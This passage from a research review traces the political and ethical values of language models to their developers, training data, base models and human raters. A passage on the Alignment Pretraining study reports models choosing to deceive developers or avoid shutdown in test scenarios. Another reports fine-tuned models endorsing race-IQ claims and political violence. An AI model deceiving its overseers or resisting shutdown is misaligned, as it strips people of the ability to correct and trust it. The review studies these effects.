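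Claude, Gemini, Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek had similar profiles when the researchers correlated each model's scores on the 107 proposals with those of every other model. DeepSeek's average correlation with the others was 0.807, close to Claude's 0.822, while Grok's was 0.627. If Chinese and American developers gave their models very different politics, DeepSeek's average should have been at least as low as Grok's.

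Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It was much more supportive than the others of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.22 against an average of −0.03. It was also more supportive of deporting people with dual citizenship and of imprisoning children.

The models tended to support whatever proposal they were asked to write about, so it is safer to compare their scores with one another than to read a positive score as approval. When the request was neutral, no model argued against any proposal in most of its texts. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Grok mostly opposed the third legal gender and almost always supported the repeal. Both positions are conservative, which suggests that Grok wasn't just more agreeable than the others.

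On 77 of the 107 proposals, most of GPT's texts were balanced, so its scores were further from the other models' on average than Grok's were. But it ranked the proposals in much the same order as the other models. A study that looked only at the size of the differences could therefore make GPT seem politically distinctive, when it had mostly just written more cautiously.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, although for Grok the centre-right Moderates were almost exactly as close. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant, and the measure favours moderate parties. The voting guides record a party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against each proposal, so a model that always wrote balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from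 every party and closest to the one with the mildest positions. The models' distances were all between 1.45 and 1.92, so they provide little evidence that any model's texts favour a particular party.

In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a Chalmers University of Technology press release about the study, researcher Moa Johansson points out that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be more in line with his own views. Grok is better evidence for a creator effect than most models, because its owner's politics are public and it differs from other models in the direction he wanted. The researchers had not finished checking the automatic judgments against human ones, but their results for Grok fit those of other tests.

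Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that seven chatbots given political quizzes had changed little in response to the politics of Washington, with Grok the one clear exception. A *Financial Times* analysis compared chatbots with tens of thousands of people's answers to political questions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, the analysis found that Grok pushed conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Here too, DeepSeek was closer to most of the American models than Grok was.

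Buyl and colleagues tested a much earlier version of Grok and found it similar to the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok may have become less like them since then, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

### Why the results conflict

Buyl and colleagues found national differences, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found hardly any. The choice of models can't fully explain this, because both studies included GPT-4o and the large version of Qwen 2.5.

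The difference in topics probably explains more. Buyl and colleagues asked about dissidents and heads of state, while *Made-in China, Thinking in America* covered divorce and casual sex. A company that offers a chatbot in China has strong reasons to control what it says about the country's leaders, but fewer to control what it says about private life. The Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values, but companies may apply this rule mainly to politically sensitive topics. A model's answers could then match Americans' views on homosexuality and the Chinese government's position on Hong Kong.

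Qwen 2.5 seems to be such a model. Like every other model in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, it answered questions about ethics more like Americans than like Chinese people, but its smaller version strongly sided with China in the disputes Bladon and Bent tested. The Swedish results also fit, since only 10 of the 97 proposals from the voting guides concerned foreign policy, defence or the European Union, which gave DeepSeek few opportunities to take China's side.

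The researchers also measured different things. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average rating for each tag before comparing regions, which removes whatever the models have in common. Suppose an American model gives human rights activists an average rating of 0.80 and a Chinese model gives them 0.70. Both ratings are favourable, but subtracting the average of 0.75 leaves 0.05 and −0.05, so the models appear to be on opposite sides. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared models with people, so values that all the models shared strongly influenced the result. Both findings can be true if models have broadly similar values and differ by smaller amounts on particular subjects.

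Prompt language accounts for some of the national differences. Buyl and colleagues' sharpest contrast was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English, so it combines the effects of language and developer. Even their regional averages may include some effect of language, because not every model supported all six languages. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) finds that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and that media control has this effect through the training text. In its tests, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. American models would therefore show some of the same pattern when prompted in Chinese.

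Language doesn't explain everything, since Qwen favoured China in English too. Using Chinese also doesn't remove the American lean on ethics. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, models answering in Chinese still resembled Americans more than they resembled Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey questions, using a participant's language raised a model's similarity to them by 0.042, and telling the model to answer as someone of their nationality raised similarity by 0.038. Being developed in the participant's country raised it by only 0.008. All three effects were small, but the effect of language was about five times that of the developer's country.

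Chinese and American models may be similar partly because both are trained on a lot of English text. About half of the text in Common Crawl is in English, and companies everywhere need as much text as they can get. Chinese companies may also have trained models on the output of American ones. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Training on another model's output is a cheap way to improve a smaller model, but it wouldn't explain how the original model acquired its values.

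The third possibility is that companies in both countries use similar methods to make their models harmless. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models resembled Americans mainly in their ratings of the statements about care, which concern avoiding harm to others. Americans and models rated these statements more highly than any others, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. A Chinese company that adopted the usual training methods could move its model towards American answers without meaning to. This explains the answers about casual sex less well, unless whoever judges harm during training already has liberal views about what is harmful.

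These causes would make models similar even if their developers disagreed about ethics. Models could also differ politically when their developers agree. Buyl and colleagues found that Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's, and they suggest that Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market while Alibaba wanted to compete internationally. If so, the difference comes from the companies' customers, and the staff of both could have the same politics. Government rules could also shape a company's model even if its staff privately disagree with them. A survey of Chinese developers could help separate these influences, but people who work under those rules might not feel free to answer honestly.

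## Studies that trace values to training data and training stages

Comparing finished models can't show which stage of training gave them the values they share. To find out, researchers need either a model's training data or the means to train models themselves. The leading companies publish little about their data, so most of this work uses small open models.

### What the pre-training text contains

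Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of the training data for three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these families because the training data are public and don't overlap. They sampled about 1.4 million documents and had language models label each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, a label that also covered non-political text.

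| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

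Left-leaning documents were more common than right-leaning ones in every dataset. The data for OLMo's later training contained less political content than the pre-training text, but the imbalance within that content was much greater.

These ratios depend on the language models that labelled the documents. On news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the rest neutral, which suggests the true ratios are higher. But mistakes on neutral text could make the measured ratios too high. About 39% of the test articles were neutral, compared with 94% of the documents in OLMo's main pre-training sample. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral documents in that sample as left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total. Ceron and colleagues also counted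 news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, which needs no classifier, and found an imbalance in the same direction in the three datasets they could check.

They then tested whether models take the same positions as their training text. They covered eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and restrictive migration rules. For each policy, a language model counted the documents in favour (S) and against (O), and the dataset's stance was

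(S − O) / (S + O)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give 0.5. The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting guides, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and repeating the question. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset used to train it, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88. It was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

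Each correlation rests on only eight policies, so even one this high doesn't prove that models copy their training text. The stances in the four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo's positions would probably match Falcon's training text almost as well as OLMo's own. Something else, such as public opinion, could also affect both the text and the model. If most people favour environmental protection, most writers and raters probably do too, and a model could learn the position from either. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal.

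Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with both public opinion and pre-training text in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* The comparison covered 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, with at least 1,500 survey respondents per case. The answers of two earlier OLMo models correlated with their own pre-training text at 0.57 and 0.63. Only two of the eight models tested correlated significantly with the survey answers, and one of those correlated only with Democrats' answers. This counts against the idea that models match the median American.

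The correlation is weaker evidence that each model learned its positions from its own data. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, correlated with the same three public text collections, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data. Llama 3 70B, one of the models tested, also labeled the stance of the documents.

### Experiments that change the text

An experiment that changes the pre-training text can establish a cause, but it takes a lot of computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which differed only in the content about AI in their training text. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip.

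The researchers gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one safe and one unsafe, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text cut this to 31%. Adding documents in which AIs behave well cut it to 9%, although these documents made up only about 1% of the text. Adding documents in which AIs behave badly raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate on scenarios they hadn't covered, from 40% to 6%.

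All four versions then had the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the unsafe option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version pre-trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the effects of pre-training don't always last in such a simple way, as the version pre-trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up safer than the ordinary one.

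These scenarios concern how an AI should behave, and many of the added documents described situations close to those in the test, so ordinary political text might have a weaker effect. *State media control influences large language models* reports that an open model answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably after extra pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media.

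### What a model inherits from its base

Many developers start from another company's pre-trained model instead of pre-training their own. Christian and colleagues studied what carries over from that model. They gave ten reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer.

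Psychologists distinguish agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, from communion, the forming and keeping of relationships. The Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. Of two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest. The difference is one of degree, since communion words also outnumbered agency words in the Llama-based models' top ten.

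To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models. In preference optimisation, the trained model's probability for an answer depends on its starting probability and its reward, so you can calculate the reward from the probabilities before and after training. The researchers did this with two separate models, treating Llama as if it were the result of training Gemma. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the implied reward depends on log q − log p.

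This difference can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by how often the models use the word:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20% of the time. The score is 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about −0.44. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores only about 0.000003, even though it is a thousand times more likely.

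In the comparison between a small Llama and a small Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 vocabulary entries, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size, up to 70 billion parameters. All of those models had some training as assistants. But the two small models already ranked agency and communion words differently straight after pre-training, so the difference began during pre-training. The study doesn't identify which text caused it.

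Christian and colleagues also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data to see whether human preferences would remove the difference. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing it seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen stayed more communal than the others even with that much data. Another team's pair of models still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

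One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are weak evidence of a position on an issue like immigration. Still, two companies could hire the same raters, collect the same judgments and get reward models with different values.

### What later training changes

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's stances leaned the same way at every stage of training, and that later training mostly strengthened them. By contrast, when Bladon and Bent tested models on international disputes, most base models were close to neutral about China, and the larger leans appeared with later training.

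The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because base models are bad at answering multiple-choice questions and a neutral score can hide a lean. Mistral's base model, for example, gave almost no probability to either answer. But Qwen's base model nearly always chose one of the two countries and still had no significant lean, so later training probably created Qwen's preference for China, or at least brought it out. The preference extended to invented countries, with Qwen favouring the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong but not the English-sounding Bretherland.

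How strongly Qwen favours China also depends on the test. Its odds of favouring China fell from 18:1 to about 2.3:1 when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and its final choices were then almost evenly split.

Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of the later training was responsible. Bhatia and colleagues ran each part separately, which let them identify the one responsible in their own models. They started with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written.

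Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it worked quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The training examples had the same tendencies. Among those related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Alpaca's examples were supportive across topics, so they may have taught the model to be agreeable more than to be liberal.

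Preference optimisation on two popular public datasets usually changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That description fits their results on abortion better than their results on climate change, where one of the three training methods raised support by 0.27.

They think the changes were small because the two answers in a typical comparison take much the same position. If a rater compares two neutral answers about immigration and prefers the better organised one, the model learns about organisation and nothing about immigration. To test this, the researchers built 9,453 comparisons in which one answer supported something and the other opposed it. When the supporting answer always won, a method that trains directly on the comparisons raised the smallest Llama's support for immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answer always won, the same method moved the model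 only part of the way towards opposition, because it also keeps the model close to what it learned in fine-tuning.

Standard reinforcement learning with a reward model barely moved the model in either direction, though weakening the penalty for moving away from its starting point allowed larger changes. If the answers in ordinary comparisons seldom differ in stance, the voting rule implicit in preference optimisation may affect a model's politics less than the example conversations it was trained on earlier. Raters' views could still matter where the answers do differ.

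Related evidence comes from much larger systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. On tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the finished products. The team had not expected this and doesn't claim it holds for other companies' models. None of the tests measured political views.

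### Narrow examples with broad effects

A small set of training examples may be able to change a model's position on immigration without mentioning immigration. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. One version of the answers favoured free markets and another leaned left. Both were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

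The researchers then asked about unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 1. The free-market data moved the average score 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved it 0.168 to the left. When asked leading questions, the fine-tuned models sometimes gave much more extreme answers, endorsing claims about race and IQ or supporting political violence.

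Data that a business might really use had similar effects. The researchers had Claude write 50 examples of workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant. Training on these moved GPT-4.1's average answer 0.152 to the left, although the advice covered topics such as hiring and performance reviews. Even training on economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

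Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what sort of person would write such answers and then answers other questions as that person would. They haven't tested this directly, but it resembles MacAskill's explanation of why models trained on insecure code began to praise Hitler. They also found an easy way to get some warning of the effect, since putting five of the training examples in a prompt usually moved an unmodified model in the same direction as fine-tuning would, but less far.

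The effect was weaker on Gemma 3, which shifted only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved GPT-4.1's leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. A company that trains on a large and varied set of examples may therefore see a much smaller shift than a customer who adapts a finished model with a few hundred examples.

The direction of a shift can also be hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but the two changed in similar ways, and neither became clearly more conservative or more liberal. Some of the change may have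 been confusion. When asked why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the southern copy once replied that it should have said 9.

### Truthfulness as a rival explanation

A model's political lean could come from training text and examples that lean one way. Developers also train models to be accurate, and that might shift their politics too.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used Pythia models of three sizes and four datasets, including one of school-level science and one of obvious everyday facts, and removed the few political examples they found. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12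 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

One possible explanation for models' left-wing lean is that left-leaning statements are more often true, so an accurate model will look left-wing whatever its developers believe. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the lean as unavoidable in a model trained to behave well. If so, a model's liberal lean would be poor evidence that its developers are liberal.

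The results for individual topics don't fit this interpretation well. If accuracy caused the left lean, the lean should be strongest on topics that evidence can settle. Scientific facts can't settle whether labour unions are good for a country, yet the reward models trained on facts leaned more than three times as far left on unions as on climate change. They also leaned right on the death penalty.

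Fulay and colleagues also checked whether false statements and right-wing ones might share phrasing. A simple model that uses only short sequences of words showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets, the everyday facts, which language models had written. Shared phrasing therefore leaves most of the effect unexplained. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so another language model may also have rated the left-leaning versions as more plausible for reasons unrelated to truth.

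The starting model may also be responsible. All these reward models began as Pythia, whose pre-training text had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four datasets that Ceron and colleagues studied. Training on facts could push a model towards the kinds of writing in which it has seen facts stated carefully, and it might pick up the politics of that writing too, though nobody has tested this. But Graham and colleagues moved one model in opposite political directions with two sets of defensible answers, so accuracy is compatible with quite different politics. Grok's conservative positions on several Swedish issues are also evidence against the claim that a left lean is inevitable.

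### How much developers choose

Developers make the decisions that shape a model's values at each stage, but often for reasons unrelated to values. A company might choose Llama over Gemma because it runs faster, or add WildChat because real conversations make a chatbot sound natural. Its model would then pick up Llama's tendency to favour freedom or the caution of an old OpenAI model, though the company intended neither. Bladon and Bent can't say whether Alibaba meant Qwen to favour China or whether the preference was a side effect of other training.

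A developer's decision can therefore give its model different values from rival models, even if nobody at the company holds those values. But a company that has measured such an effect and leaves it in place is also making a decision.

A trait can be hard to remove even when its source is known. Google DeepMind reports that filtering out fine-tuning examples with an undesirable trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing that trait from Gemini. The traits it examined include negative emotion and confusion about the date. In the pre-training experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples also had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Developers may therefore find it easier to add a value on purpose than to remove one the model acquired by accident.

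Most of the models in these studies have between 2 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on public datasets. The leading commercial systems are much larger, and their developers can write private training examples to fit their own specifications. Size alone doesn't seem to remove inherited values, since the gap between Llama and Gemma grew in larger models and narrow fine-tuning had a stronger effect on GPT-4.1 than on the smaller Gemma 3. But a company with better examples and more computing power may be better at overriding inherited values. None of these studies traces a political position of a current frontier model to particular training data, and outsiders can't do so while companies keep that data secret.

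## Experiments on who rates the answers

If a model's values come partly from the people who rate its answers, an obvious way to correct a slanted model is to hire more representative raters. Whether this would work depends on how much a model changes when different people rate its answers, and on how much freedom the raters have.

### Who has rated commercial models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a company's raters, though it is now several years old. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly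 90% had a university degree.

These contractors had passed a test of how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The researchers marked which texts were sensitive and ranked model answers by quality, then compared each candidate's judgments with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate requests and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. A candidate from Manila whose sense of what is offensive differed sharply from the researchers' would probably not have been hired.

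The contractors followed written instructions, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. For training data, the instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluation, so the same person could have good reason to prefer one answer in training and a different one in the evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instructions also made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging. An instruction like that could also make a model noncommittal about politics, whatever the raters' own political views.

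According to the paper, the model was aligned mostly to the preferences of the contractors and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The paper also includes the preferences of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the requests for which the contractors ranked answers. The waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees, so the early customers came disproportionately from the company's own networks. The developers' outlook could therefore influence the model in several ways, even though contractors made most of the individual choices.

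Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models resembled the company's raters, but they compared the models only with Americans. Their finding therefore can't show whether it mattered that nearly half of the raters who answered the survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

Much less is public about who rates the answers of current models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) notes that companies disclose little about how they use human feedback. Public datasets give some idea of the numbers involved. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in a widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which Anthropic released in 2022. That is an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons per person.

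Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, released a larger set from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. It published the data for research, so the data isn't evidence of who rates answers for Meta's own products.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether raters' identity changes a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each person rated five answers to questions about gender, using a five-point scale for each of five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a small model without safety training, so that some would be offensive.

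Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the fine-tuned models' answers. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points.

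These effects are modest, and they come from a more extreme change than any company is likely to make. Moving from a pool of liberals to an even mix of liberals and conservatives might have about half the effect. Conservatives and Black people had both given the original answers higher marks, so their ratings may have taught the models to treat more of those answers as good examples. The results therefore don't mean that either group cares less about emotions. The measure of improvement also depended on how GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, although its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

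People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned from women who often disagreed with one another.

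How the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more than whose ratings they were.

| What changed | Quality measured | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters instead of conservative ones | Emotional awareness | 5.0 |
| White raters instead of Black ones | Emotional awareness | 4.7 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | 3.4 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-way choice | Toxicity | 4.4 |
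| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 |
| Direct training on comparisons instead of a form of reinforcement learning | Toxicity | 13.9 |

Raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the model before fine-tuning, while taking a majority vote cut it by 15.8. Using only unanimous ratings cut it by 3.9, perhaps because so few ratings were left. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information.

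However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, with a cut of 22.9 points, even though an average also replaces several opinions with one number. The advantage may come from registering strong objections. If two people rate an answer's toxicity as 1 and a third rates it 5, a majority vote records 1 and ignores the objection, while the average of 2.3, rounded to 2, still partly reflects it.

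The experiment covered one topic, two rich countries and fairly small models. An earlier study, *Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), found that raters' identities affected models even less predictably. The researchers showed 1,000 people pairs of similar online comments about different groups, such as Catholics and women, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. Answers varied with age, politics and education.

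The researchers then trained models to predict these judgments. A model trained on one group's answers usually predicted that group no better than models trained on other groups did. Some people, such as those aged 38 or over, were easier to predict regardless of whose answers the model was trained on. These models only predicted judgments and didn't hold conversations, but reward models do a similar job. Representation did help when the researchers trained a separate model for each group and combined them with equal weights. For people who belonged to several groups, this gave better predictions than one model trained on everybody's answers.

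OpenAI had run a similar test on its own contractors. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of contractors in the held-out group. Guessing would get 50%, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement over guessing carried over to new people. But those people had passed the same screening, so the result is a poor guide to how well the models would have predicted the choices of anyone OpenAI turned away.

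### The answers on offer

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the raters' choices can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from five countries. Participants read everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned in opposite directions on one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The third answer was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's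 Llama.

People's preferences varied widely within every country. The answers that 21 models gave in English were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side and covered only 41% of people's preferences. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. When the researchers collected four ordinary answers from a model, as a company might for its raters, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

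They then tested whether raters could correct this lean by replacing the raters with an AI judge that always picked whichever answer was closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. This simulates a pool of raters who all want the same thing, which should move a model much further than any realistic change of raters. When the judge chose between ordinary answers from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only slightly more often than chance.

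Next, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values. Models trained on the same judge's choices among these answers beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge agreed with human labels 86% of the time on one axis and 78% on the other, but it judged both sets of answers, so its mistakes can't easily explain such a large difference. This is strong evidence that changing the raters achieves little unless the answers change too.

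Using several companies' models doesn't guarantee much variety either. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and told them to recommend one. Ten people judged each dilemma. Where the people split evenly, a typical model still recommended the same action more than 91% of the time. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten model families, on average more than 83% of the replies favoured the same action. Telling the models to pick one action probably made them look more decisive than they are in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why they picked the same one.

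### What people want and what their choices record

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave raters more freedom than OpenAI had. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 models about subjects they chose and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversial subjects, but didn't tell participants what counted as a good answer. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

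Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with their own values averaged 54, and opinions on it varied widely. Many members of a representative pool might therefore not want a model to reflect their values. These stated priorities were only weakly correlated with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers.

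Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what the same participants wrote when Kirk and colleagues asked them to instruct an AI in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people wanted facts from reputable sources, some wanted every side of an issue, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. Two people who each chose the answer about immigration that they considered more truthful could therefore choose opposite answers.

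Other requests conflicted with each other. About 15% of participants mentioned how human an AI should seem, and of these, 57% wanted it to be humanlike and 33% did not. Another 11% brought up limits on what an AI will say. Of these, 65% wanted such limits and 23% rejected them, some as censorship. Many people also attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to. A choice between two answers doesn't record these conditions or the person's reasons. The percentages are rough, because participants wrote only about 40 words on average and the two people who classified the responses agreed only moderately.

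People's choices can conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses that contained factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. That is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it helps explain why a company might want to keep written instructions for its raters.

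A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant held the same conversation with two unnamed models and then chose between them. The researchers used this framework, called HUMAINE, to rank models and didn't train any.

People's ratings differed more by age than by politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from Mistral, came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it fell from second place to tenth. A company that balanced its raters by party but hired mostly young people could therefore miss the larger difference between age groups.

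Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and health and sport were the most common subjects, so participants often had little reason to compare the models' ethics. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and would benefit if AI companies wanted more representative raters, though their finding about politics weakens the case for balancing raters by party.

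Only 1.1% of the requests OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. This may help explain why Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary comparisons usually do little to change a model's stances.

### AI models as raters

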